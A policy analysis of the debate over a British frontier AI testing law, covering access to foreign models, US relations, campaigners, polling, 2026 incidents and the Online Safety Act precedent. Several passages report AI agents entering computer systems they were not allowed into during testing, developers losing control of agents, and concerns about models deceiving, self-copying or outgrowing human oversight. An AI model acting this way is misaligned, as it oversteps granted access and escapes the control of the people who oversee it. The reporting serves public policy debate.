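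## Would a British law cost Britain access to the best models?

Jonathan Reynolds's case against a frontier law depends on how he expects foreign companies to react. He told the BBC that a legal step would be counter-productive if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result, Constantin reports. The dispute is about how likely a testing law is to cause that loss, and Reynolds assumes an answer in this remark without arguing for it.

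The evidence suggests that a narrow duty to test would delay the arrival of some models in Britain and keep very few out. It also suggests that the biggest threat to British access in 2026 came from the American government, when Britain had no frontier law.

### Access for customers and access for AISI

Reynolds was talking mainly about British customers' access to models. The Guardian reported that day that officials were worried about access for AISI, which sees models before customers do. A law could affect the two kinds of access quite differently.

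The worry for customers arises because Britain has no frontier developer of its own. Smith argues that quick access to foreign models is therefore vital for security as well as business. He gives an example from October 2026, when somebody using OpenAI's tools had just found a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. If a British company got such a tool a month after its attackers did, it would be exposed for that month, so a law that delays a model for safety reasons can make some people less safe.

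AISI's early access depends on companies' goodwill, which officials fear a new regulator would exhaust. A legal duty would make some of this access compulsory, but probably only for models on sale in Britain and only for what the statute listed. Ministers would be exchanging broad access that companies can withdraw for narrower access guaranteed by law. This would have looked like a poor exchange in 2025, but it has looked better since September 2026, when AISI lost its early access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models for 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count.

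### What 375 model releases show

The best data on customers' access come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI looked for models that reached Britain or the EU later than the United States, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason. Companies delayed or withheld 7% of the releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

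Those percentages work out at about 26 British cases and 41 European ones, which fits the study's total of 68 if a model held back from both markets counts twice. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, and they attribute nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Their caution is warranted, because a company that isn't ready to launch has an interest in blaming a regulator.

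The main regulatory cause of the delays was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seemed to face more trouble than those that handle only text. The study found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases, a finding reflected in the title of Figueiredo (2026), *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025, so the data cover only ten months of them, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end. The study therefore can't rule out that the AI Act causes delays, and of the laws it covers, the Act is the closest to a British frontier law.

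The findings partly support Reynolds, because companies do hold models back over legal risk and have done so in Britain. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers in the EU and the UK should be "calibrated to the risk of regulatory barriers causing delays", which is a fair use of the findings. Smith's use of the 7% figure to argue against the AI clause in the cyber bill is less justified, because data protection law seems to have caused most of the regulatory delays and the clause does not concern data protection.

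A data protection ruling can also be much harder to comply with than a testing requirement. If a regulator decides that a company had no right to train on certain people's data, the company may have to change how it builds the model, whereas a law that only requires AISI to examine the finished model would just make the company hand it over and wait.

The study offers little evidence that Britain would lose the best models, rather than get some models late. GovAI ranked models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and found that Britain never had to wait for the top-ranked model. The EU did once, for 71 days, when Anthropic held back the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but European software developers could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the same day as Americans. Meta delayed or withheld more of its releases than any other company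 in the study, about 15% in the UK and 26% in the EU.

Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection rules, but companies held back fewer models from Britain. GovAI says this is because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they applied to language models. If GovAI is right, a British frontier law would cause fewer delays with a regulator that could tell companies quickly and clearly how to comply.

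Delays also became rarer. Among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026, the researchers found none that a company had held back from either market. The new obstacle was restricted release, in which only selected organisations get a model. American export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos, which was already restricted, and Fable, which had been widely available. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier than regulation.

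### Can Parliament set the terms of sale?

According to Constantin, Liam Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Legally it can, just as it can for imported medicines, cars and toys. But that doesn't settle whether AI companies would accept the terms or stay away, which depends on how burdensome the terms would be.

Suppose a new model would earn its developer £500 million a month worldwide, including £15 million from Britain, and a British law requires a month-long test before release there. The figures are invented, though a developer could realistically face this choice. If the company holds the model back everywhere until the test ends, it loses £500 million. If it launches elsewhere first and reaches Britain a month late, it loses £15 million. If it abandons Britain, it loses £15 million every month. A company interested only in sales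 would make British customers wait a month. British customers wouldn't have to wait if AISI received the model a month before the planned launch.

The calculation changes if the company risks something worse than a delay under the law. A fine based on worldwide sales, or an order to hand over the model's weights, could easily outweigh the £180 million a year that the company earns in Britain. A power to halt a release would, by design, deprive British customers of the model whenever the regulator used it. The argument that Britain would lose access to the best models is therefore fairly strong against the toughest items on the select committee's list, but weak against the short bill of 2024, which would mostly have required companies to do what they had already promised.

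There is a little evidence of how technology companies respond to British rules. After Britain's competition regulator imposed binding requirements on Google's search business, Google announced that it would give publishers more control over the use of their work worldwide. Soon afterwards, in the Lords debate of June 2026, a peer who chairs the News Media Association took this as proof that "big tech will not flee" from proportionate regulation, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a parliamentary news site. He is not neutral, because the publishers he speaks for gain from the requirements, but Google did choose to change its product.

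In October Narayan said he was proud that ministers had stood up to "the richest man in the world" and had the British position "upheld in practice". He was apparently referring to Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, and to the dispute over sexual images. A minister who says that can't easily argue that Britain has no leverage over foreign AI companies.

Neither example involved a company holding back a new frontier model, so Byrne is partly guessing too. But ministers seem less worried about access than Reynolds implied. On Smith's reading, the clause they proposed for the cyber bill in October would let them require foreign developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. The clause could cover a developer if, for example, a British energy company relied on its model. If a legal duty to test would drive developers away, this clause could too.

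### If the developers are all abroad

Reynolds also argued that a British law would achieve little. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies build the most advanced models first in the United States and then, after a lag, in China. Constantin reports that he added that having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules.

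This argument is persuasive against a law meant to slow AI development. A British ban on the largest training runs would probably stop very little, because the leading companies do such training elsewhere. Open-weight models strengthen the argument. Narayan said in October that the open distribution of increasingly capable models made it "impossible to be an isolated island".

But Labour had promised requirements on developers, which needn't slow anything down and can give hospitals and banks early warning of attacks. Reynolds's conclusion that Britain shouldn't legislate doesn't follow from the claim that it can't control the race.

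His arguments that British law can't influence foreign developers and that it would drive them away are also hard to reconcile, because developers would leave only if they took the law's burden seriously. Both can be true only when a rule is burdensome enough to make companies leave and the British market is too small to make them comply. That is probably true of a rule that delays a model worldwide, but it is hard to see how it could be true of a test that most of the companies already take voluntarily.

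Britain would be in a stronger position if it made rules jointly with other countries. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) describes Reynolds as warning about unilateral British regulation, so his warning may not apply to joint rules. In the invented example, suppose countries that bring in 40% of the developer's sales all required the same test and accepted one another's results. The developer would lose £200 million a month in sales by withdrawing from those countries, compared with £15 million for Britain alone, and would need to pass only one test to stay in all of them. The EU and California already have frontier AI laws, so Britain would not be the first to legislate.

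Even some opponents of domestic regulation like this idea. In the June debate a Conservative peer spoke against "more red tape" and a cross-sector AI regulator, which he said would favour rich companies that can afford compliance departments. He wanted ministers to negotiate transnational rules and build them into trade agreements, starting with the United States and perhaps adding Switzerland. He wanted the rules based on the First Amendment, the American constitution's protection of free speech, and complained that the EU puts safety ahead of liberty and innovation.

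His speech shows why joint rules are hard to write. Copying the EU would annoy the US government, while following the peer's advice would leave Britain with rules that have little in common with the EU's. Both might accept a test of whether a model helps people break into computer networks, because it has very little to do with free speech. That would favour a narrow frontier law over a broad one.

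### Relations with Washington

When the bill was delayed in February 2025, Labour sources said ministers wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration. They had good commercial reasons. In September 2025 the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. The United States reportedly suspended it that December in a dispute over issues including food standards and Britain's digital services tax. Britain still had no frontier AI law, so delaying one had not protected the deal, though it may have prevented another dispute.

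The administration then became much more involved in frontier AI. In early June 2026 Trump issued an executive order on reviewing new frontier models before release. Peers who discussed it that week disagreed about what it required. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, said the order compelled developers to submit their models, and asked whether Britain would mandate testing "as the US has now done". Another peer described it as a clearing house for vetting models and urged ministers to go "one step further than the Americans" by making a British version mandatory.

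The order was probably voluntary for developers. In July a White House official told CNBC that the administration did not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). An October Reuters report, carried in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), says Trump had "repeatedly dismissed" binding safety requirements and that his position was only now appearing to shift. That would be an odd description if he had made testing compulsory four months earlier. Supporters of a British law should therefore be careful about citing the order as a precedent for a legal duty.

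In practice, the administration had plenty of power without one. CNBC's sources said it was now deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. OpenAI had restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The administration could also fall back on export controls, which are compulsory.

On 9 October Trump's new AI task force went further and said developers must report security incidents involving their models. If American officials enforce this requirement, they could hardly object in principle to a British law requiring developers to report the same incidents.

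They might still object to Britain compelling American companies to hand over unreleased models. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the September request to keep new models from AISI so that American systems could be secured before partners saw the models. "Because they're American companies," a senior official told Politico, as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The official also called it the administration's policy for every new frontier model.

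A British testing duty could conflict with that policy. If the law forbade sales in Britain until AISI had tested a model, and the White House kept the model from AISI until the White House's review was over, the company would have to delay its British launch to satisfy both governments. Parliament could reduce the conflict by letting AISI rely on American results, or by allowing sales to begin while AISI waited for access. Either choice would weaken the duty, because AISI would learn about some dangers secondhand or later.

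Britain got its early access back without a statute when the US reversed course in October, which gives ministers a reasonable argument for diplomacy. But Reynolds also has to show that passing a law would make another interruption more likely. Holding off on legislation did not prevent the one in September. Washington restricted access for its own reasons and could do so again whatever Parliament decides.

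### Has Britain already banned superintelligence?

Narayan claimed at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence through its copyright law and its shortage of energy and data centres. If he was right, a frontier law would be largely redundant.

Unlike a ban, a shortage of data centres lasts only until enough are built, and Labour came to power promising to remove the planning barriers to building them. If the shortage is what keeps Britain safe from superintelligence, the government's growth policy is slowly removing that protection.

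Copyright is also a poor substitute for a safety law. John Buyers, the lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law, told Breese that copyright owners generally enforce their rights through civil claims and that training on unlicensed material is unlikely to be a crime. An official who feared a model was dangerous could not use copyright to stop it. A publisher could sue, but could then accept a payment and let the training continue.

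The courts have not confirmed Narayan's reading either. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing told Breese that Getty's case against Stability AI was the closest the courts had come to testing how copyright applies to AI development, but the case produced no ruling on training.

Copyright law also applies regardless of how dangerous a model is. A model that can attack a power station may comply with it if the maker paid for every document, while copying unlicensed music in Britain to build a harmless songwriting program may infringe. Within weeks of claiming that Britain had banned superintelligence, Narayan said in his speech at Imperial College on 12 October that we were crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence".

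### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham would rather begin with an international agreement. He wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the group in 2027, built on the four principles he set out for MPs. The Prime Minister's Office says AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the group's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered other countries AISI's expertise.

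The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement because both the United States and China belong to it. A G20 agreement could bind the governments with jurisdiction over nearly all frontier developers, which no British Act can do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI is well placed to act as an honest broker because it has strong technical staff and belongs to neither AI superpower.

The case for urgency comes from AISI's letter to Burnham of 29 November. In it, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there was no known way to ensure "that an AI model consistently acts as its developers intend" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also described how far companies already use AI to build AI. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. That figure measures how heavily OpenAI uses the agents, not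 how much they discover.

They said in the letter that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reports. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control it.

Burnham's timetable fits badly with that warning. The G20 leaders meet in November 2027, a year after the letter, and he accepted that the world could not wait until then. An ordinary bill takes about a year, so one introduced early in 2027 could become law around the time of the summit. Ministers therefore gain little by finishing the diplomacy before they start drafting.

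The summit may also produce very little. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from CSIS, an American think tank, describes how international meetings on AI have moved away from safety towards investment, adoption and national sovereignty, and how the federal government has actively opposed American states that tried to regulate frontier AI. Britain contributed to the shift in international meetings when it declined to sign the Paris declaration in 2025. Since then, the warnings have grown louder and Washington has begun reviewing models, so the 2027 meeting may go better, but Burnham has no guarantee.

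Even a successful compact would not replace a domestic law, because G20 declarations have no legal force. A binding treaty would put duties on private companies in Britain only if Parliament legislated to carry it out. G20 leaders endorsed a 15% global minimum tax on large companies in October 2021, for example, but Britain could not collect it until Parliament passed an Act in 2023. The United States could easily treat an AI compact as it treated the tax. It never adopted the matching rules and later negotiated an exemption from much of the system for its own multinationals.

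Burnham could carry out the compact without legislation by asking companies to follow it, as he has done so far. Companies would probably cooperate most of the time. But two of his guardrails, prompt incident reports and independent checks, are most valuable when a developer has something to hide, and nobody can enforce a request.

Parliament could also pass the law and delay its effect. Acts often let ministers decide when particular sections come into force, so a testing duty could wait until several other large markets had adopted similar rules. This would answer Reynolds's objection to acting alone and give Burnham a finished text to show other governments. But ministers might never bring the duty into force. In 1928 Parliament passed an Act to fix the date of Easter, and no government has yet brought it into force.

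### Evidence and predictions

Some of the government's case is well supported. Britain depends on foreign developers, a British sales rule can't stop open-weight models from spreading, and companies have sometimes held models back for legal reasons. These are good reasons to keep a frontier law narrow and its tests quick.

The prediction that a testing duty would lose Britain the best models is weakly supported by present evidence, because even stricter European data protection enforcement mostly caused delays. A bad reaction from the US government is more plausible, since it has now shown it is willing to interrupt AISI's access, but nobody knows whether a statute would make that more likely. Narayan's claim about superintelligence rests mostly on a mistake about the law, so better data won't make it correct.

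Byrne is also making a prediction. No company has yet had to choose between accepting a compulsory British test and leaving the British market, and Google's concessions on search are only a rough guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic would do.

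## Who has pressed for the law, and what has the pressure achieved?

Since 2024, MPs and peers from several parties, research institutes and former AI company staff have asked ministers for binding rules on AI developers. By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were asking too. But these groups want different laws, and most voters who favour regulation worry more about other issues. Ministers have changed how they talk about AI, spent more money on it and reorganised themselves. The closest they have come to imposing a legal duty on frontier developers is a clause in the cyber bill.

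### ControlAI's supporters in Parliament

ControlAI runs the most organised campaign, and its main concern is human extinction. On its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, the group cites experts who rank the risk of extinction with nuclear war, and argues that a ban on developing superintelligent AI would prevent it. It briefs MPs and peers and asks them to sign public statements. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that more than 100 of them had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, which was similar to Labour's manifesto promise.

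In September 2026 the group's supporters asked for much more. More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, urging him to back Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence and to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Labour's John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith both signed.

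The signatories make up only about one in twenty members of the two Houses, and several of the best-known sit in the Lords. Given the majority Labour won in 2024, nearly 90 of its MPs would have to switch sides to defeat the government, and without a frontier bill they have no vote on which to rebel.

Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills are mainly a way to get attention. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described Sobel's bill that day alongside a similar effort in the United States.

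Asking for a ban on superintelligence probably made it easier for ministers to say no. Kanishka Narayan could reply that Britain had in effect banned it already, which would not have answered a request for compulsory testing. Supporters of the ban can argue that testing is too weak for a danger this large, and that their demand makes a testing law look moderate. That strategy may work in time, but ministers have so far refused both a ban and compulsory testing.

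### Committees, researchers and former employees

Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes a case that ministers should find easier to accept because it is about growth. The committee argues that businesses and public bodies won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that the recent incidents have damaged trust. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in extra annual output.

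Those figures indicate what is at stake if adoption stalls, but not how much a frontier law would help. People also use products they distrust. In autumn 2026, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons used AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust. But a hospital needs more assurance before relying on a model than someone asking a chatbot for a recipe, so the committee may be right about the users that matter most for productivity.

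Byrne has also asked companies to state their positions publicly. Before the hearing on 13 October 2026, his committee published questions for them in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). The questions included whether the law should require testing before release, and whether firms would accept compulsory reporting of deceptive behaviour or unauthorised copying by their models. Koopman (2026) called this a summons in *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*, but the committee had only invited the companies.

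At the hearing, a former OpenAI researcher told MPs that AI firms were taking "catastrophically high" risks (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). The evidence included a secondhand account of an Anthropic employee who had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. This is poor evidence about the size of the risk, since nobody can check how the employee reached the number. Insider testimony is more useful on what companies do internally, which outsiders can't see.

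Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP and former engineer at Ofcom, the communications regulator, has pressed ministers on misinformation and harmful content. In July 2025 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which she chaired, asked for legislation to bring generative AI platforms under the same kind of duties as other risky online services. The government declined. The proposed legislation would not have required developers to show AISI their unreleased models.

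The Ada Lovelace Institute comes closer to combining the two concerns. In 2024 it argued that AISI needed legal powers to access models and that the state should be able to block an unsafe release, but it also wants rules on discrimination and everyday uses of AI. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain.

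One short bill can't satisfy everyone who has pressed for a law. If ministers introduced a testing law, ControlAI could still call it too weak, and the human rights committee could still say it ignored most of the problem.

### Why would OpenAI ask for regulation?

In September 2026 OpenAI asked the US Congress, rather than Parliament, for mandatory national safety rules. According to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the company wanted set testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory evaluations before deployment. The rules would depend on what a model can do. A senior OpenAI executive also endorsed a plan for compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

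At Byrne's hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic urged MPs to regulate AI, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (2026), which relays a report in Wired. Less than eight weeks later, Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law, partly for fear that companies would keep their models out of Britain. The appeal weakens his argument somewhat, because it came from two of the companies he was worried about, but a general request for rules doesn't commit either company to accepting a British testing duty.

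The September appeal is only partly the reversal described in Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's request for strict rules is newer, but it already preferred national ones in 2024, when it opposed a California safety bill partly on the grounds that such rules should come from the federal government.

The Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain, in a story Global News published as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*. OpenAI's most obvious gain in the United States would be a single set of federal rules, if Congress also overrode the states' AI laws. Rules can also protect large firms from smaller competitors. Spending £20 million on compliance would be a nuisance for OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business, though Labour's pledge covered only a handful of companies and would have spared most start-ups.

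In Britain, OpenAI might gain more from a law that binds its closest rival, Anthropic. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test. A legal duty to take the tests would add very little to what OpenAI already does, and would stop a competitor from saving time by skipping them. It could also reassure customers and investors after a year of bad news about OpenAI's agents.

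A company can have selfish reasons for supporting a good rule. But without a bill, its support commits it to very little. If ministers published a clause letting a regulator halt a release, OpenAI would have to say whether it accepted it, and its answer would show much more about its position than its appeal to MPs did.

### The people who doubt it

Businesses often object to uncertainty as much as cost. The trade association techUK welcomed the Conservatives' 2023 plan to leave AI to existing regulators. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, complaining that it created legal uncertainties for developers and went beyond the AI Act. A company can plan for a strict rule if it knows what the rule requires, but it would have to guess how to meet a duty to make a model "safe enough".

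Growth advocates add that most of AI's benefits will come from ordinary businesses using it, and that ministers can easily frighten those businesses with talk of catastrophe. This is a good reason to draft a frontier law narrowly but a weaker reason to have none, because a rule covering five or six developers would put no direct duty on a bakery that uses a chatbot.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a deeper objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would probably fail and could make society more fragile by concentrating power, so governments should put more effort into resilience, such as better cyber defences. Their argument is strong against licensing or a ban but much weaker against incident reporting, which they supported, because defenders need to know what has gone wrong.

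Other critics think that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm that is already happening. In 2023, before the Bletchley summit, the Trades Union Congress warned its host, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, not to overlook the "here and now" threat to jobs, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*. Breese describes the same conflict in 2026, citing as present harms damage to users' mental health and a false AI intelligence report that could have escalated into war.

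The critics have some evidence from Britain that fear of catastrophe has taken money and expert attention from present harms. When Peter Kyle narrowed AISI's work to security in 2025, the institute stopped working on bias. In Parliament, though, present harms have taken priority. Ministers have found time for clauses on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images but have never introduced a frontier bill.

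A British minister considering a frontier law has to weigh the 70 signatures in Westminster against pressure from Washington. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Donald Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

### What the polls measure

Support for regulation is high when pollsters ask about it directly. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed more than 2,000 British adults for ControlAI, and 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Sixty per cent wanted to outlaw AI that is smarter than humans. ControlAI, a campaign group, paid for the poll, and the questions did not mention drawbacks, such as getting new models later than other countries. But less partisan surveys also suggest that the public favours regulation. In late 2024 the Ada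 Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, questioned 3,513 people, and 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

British Social Attitudes research published by the National Centre for Social Research in July 2025 also found the support equally high among people with left-wing and right-wing views. This makes a law politically safe for any government to pass, but it gives parties little reason to fight for one, since no rival is winning votes by opposing it.

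Answers about extinction depend heavily on how the question is worded. On 10 September 2026, in a week of public warnings about AI, YouGov asked whether AI "ending all human life is a realistic or unrealistic prospect". The wording sets no date and no probability, so someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably choose "realistic". Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) asked people to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI, about as many as would mention natural disasters. In YouGov's 2023 polling, 18% said their first thought about AI concerned humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

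Worry has probably grown since then. A YouGov headline from September 2026 was *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The next month, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants.

Much of this worry has little to do with frontier testing. King's College London surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over between 16 and 22 April 2026. Seven in ten were worried about AI's economic impact, and six in ten thought it would destroy more jobs than it created (*Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work*, 2026). The same study found strong support for tighter regulation and government-backed retraining (Horton, 2026, *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption*). But a law that sends models to AISI would not help workers who want tighter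 regulation because they fear redundancy.

The Office for National Statistics found a similar pattern when it asked adults how AI could harm them. They mentioned difficulty telling whether news is fake (81%), use of their personal data without consent (77%) and a greater chance of cybercrime (63%). A frontier law would help with cybercrime but do very little about fake news or the use of personal data.

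In an ONS survey from 3 to 28 June 2026, the important issues facing the country that people named most often were the cost of living (88%), the NHS (78%) and the economy (70%), not AI. Voters can want an AI law and still choose a party because of hospital waiting lists, and ministers know this. Ministers would lose few votes by delaying the law, and if it did prevent a disaster, the people it saved would never know. A company that disliked the law, however, would complain immediately and might cancel an investment.

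Governments often pass technical legislation that voters barely notice, usually because a department wants it and nobody powerful objects, but the frontier bill has lacked a department willing to push it through. Public concern can rise very fast after a visible injury, as it did over online safety when bereaved families campaigned.

### What the 2026 incidents changed

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly got into computer systems they were not supposed to enter. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) reported that several did so while developers were testing them, which showed how hard it is to contain unexpected behaviour and led to calls for tighter regulation. Breese mentions reports of cyberattacks by American companies' AI agents on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused AI companies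 of failing to act responsibly. On the day of Byrne's hearing, the head of MI5, the domestic security service, described hostile groups' interest in using AI for biological weapons.

In November, an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which has the largest budget in government, forced officials to take some services offline. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, but by 30 November the authorities had not identified them.

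The incidents abroad were a stronger argument for the frontier bill than the November attack. Developers had lost control of their own agents, and a duty to contain models and report escapes would apply directly to that failure. In the November attack, people used AI as a weapon. Nobody can say whether a testing law would have helped unless investigators establish which model the attackers used and how they got past its safeguards. If it was an open-weight model from abroad, the law might have made no difference. Better defences would help in either case, so it was natural for ministers to start with them.

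The biggest change was in what ministers said. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Burnham had previously said others had to persuade him to give AI its own cabinet minister. By the end of November he was warning of a tipping point. On 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of an attack, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026).

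More money also followed the incidents, though they may not explain much of it. Officials usually negotiate a Budget for months, so the November attack is very unlikely to have prompted the £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence. Britain was already spending heavily by international standards. ABC News puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

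Some of the reorganisation also predates the autumn campaign, since Burnham set up the AI Taskforce in July. His cabinet committee on AI and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences came after the November attack. The committee could eventually agree on a bill, and having the prime minister as chair would help, but it imposes no new requirements on anyone outside government.

Changes to the law have been much smaller. The government proposed its AI clause for the cyber bill on 19 October, six days after Byrne's hearing and a month before the attack on the department. The earlier incidents probably helped produce the clause, since Narayan had just told Parliament he wanted a way to report near misses. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee plans to compare the new protections with the evidence it hears about companies' testing and incident reporting. After the November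 attack, ministers added only a commitment to another review.

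## How did the Online Safety Act become law?

The Online Safety Act 2023, Britain's closest precedent for a frontier law, requires websites and apps to deal with illegal content and protect children from harmful content, and Ofcom enforces it. Five prime ministers held office between October 2017, when ministers published their first proposals, and July 2025, when the main duties to protect children took effect. Darren Jones, then a senior minister under Keir Starmer, said in 2026 that the Act "took eight years to get done" (Meakin-Durrant, *Westminster ‘must get better at governing for a world with AI’*).

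| Date | Step | Prime minister |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Green paper (a discussion document) | Theresa May |
| April 2019 | White paper proposing a legal duty of care | Theresa May |
| May 2021 | Draft bill | Boris Johnson |
| March 2022 | Bill introduced in the Commons | Boris Johnson |
| September and October 2022 | Bill on hold | Liz Truss |
| October 2023 | Royal Assent | Rishi Sunak |
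| March and July 2025 | Main duties in force | Keir Starmer |

The green paper from May's government was mild, proposing a voluntary code of practice and a levy on social media companies. By May 2018 the culture secretary, Matt Hancock, had decided to legislate, partly because only four of the 14 companies he had invited to talks had come.

The white paper's main idea came from Lorna Woods, a law professor, and Will Perrin, a former civil servant. They compared a social network to a public place whose owner must take reasonable care of visitors. Under this approach, the state regulates how a company runs its service, and the company deals with individual posts.

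Ministers needed two more years to produce a draft bill. A committee of MPs and peers then spent several months looking for faults in it. After Johnson resigned in July 2022, the government postponed the Commons debates, and Truss left office before they resumed. The bill received Royal Assent 19 months after its introduction.

Companies then had another 17 months before the first duties applied, because Ofcom had to write the detailed rules. The internet lawyer Graham Smith thinks in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) that this delay resulted from the Act's design, because Parliament had asked Ofcom to write and consult on dozens of statutory documents, with safeguards on how it used its powers. Ofcom gave peers a similar explanation when they complained about its pace.

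### Grieving parents and a regulator in waiting

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017, a month after the green paper came out. At her inquest in September 2022, the court examined what Instagram and Pinterest had shown her. In her last six months, she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts, about 2,100 of which concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. The coroner found that online content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

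An independent official had questioned the companies' witnesses and traced one child's death partly to their products. Technology policy rarely has such evidence. The finding came while the bill was on hold. It did not prove that the bill would have saved her, but it made the bill very hard for any minister to abandon.

Molly's father, Ian Russell, campaigned for the law for years, and other bereaved parents joined him. They also changed its contents. Families had struggled to get data from platforms after a child died, and Baroness Kidron, who later led the copyright revolt in the Lords, took up their case. The Act lets Ofcom demand such data on behalf of a coroner.

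The NSPCC, a major children's charity, lobbied throughout. The Conservatives had promised online safety legislation in their 2019 manifesto, and Labour mostly complained that the bill was too weak, so ministers faced more pressure to toughen the bill than to drop it. In January 2023 nearly 50 Conservative MPs threatened to rebel unless the bill allowed senior managers to be prosecuted for serious failures to protect children, and the government gave way.

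Ministers also picked the regulator early, saying in February 2020, more than three years before the Act passed, that they were minded to appoint Ofcom. Ofcom already regulated broadcasters, and it began regulating some video-sharing sites in November 2020. It hired specialists and planned its codes before the Act passed, and opened its first major consultation two weeks after Royal Assent. If ministers had set up a new body after the Act passed, the 17-month gap would almost certainly have been longer.

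### The two disputes that nearly stopped it

The bill of March 2022 covered some content that was legal but harmful to adults, such as posts promoting eating disorders. The largest platforms would have had to assess the risks and state in their terms of service how they treated such posts, though they could have chosen to leave them up. Critics argued that a company facing a huge fine would delete anything doubtful, so the state would end up suppressing speech that Parliament had never banned.

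Several Conservatives agreed, including Kemi Badenoch, who said during the 2022 leadership contest that the bill was legislating for "hurt feelings". In November 2022 Michelle Donelan, then the culture secretary, dropped the adult provisions. Instead, the largest platforms would have to offer adults tools to filter out some kinds of content, and enforce their own rules. She kept the duties to protect children, which had much wider support.

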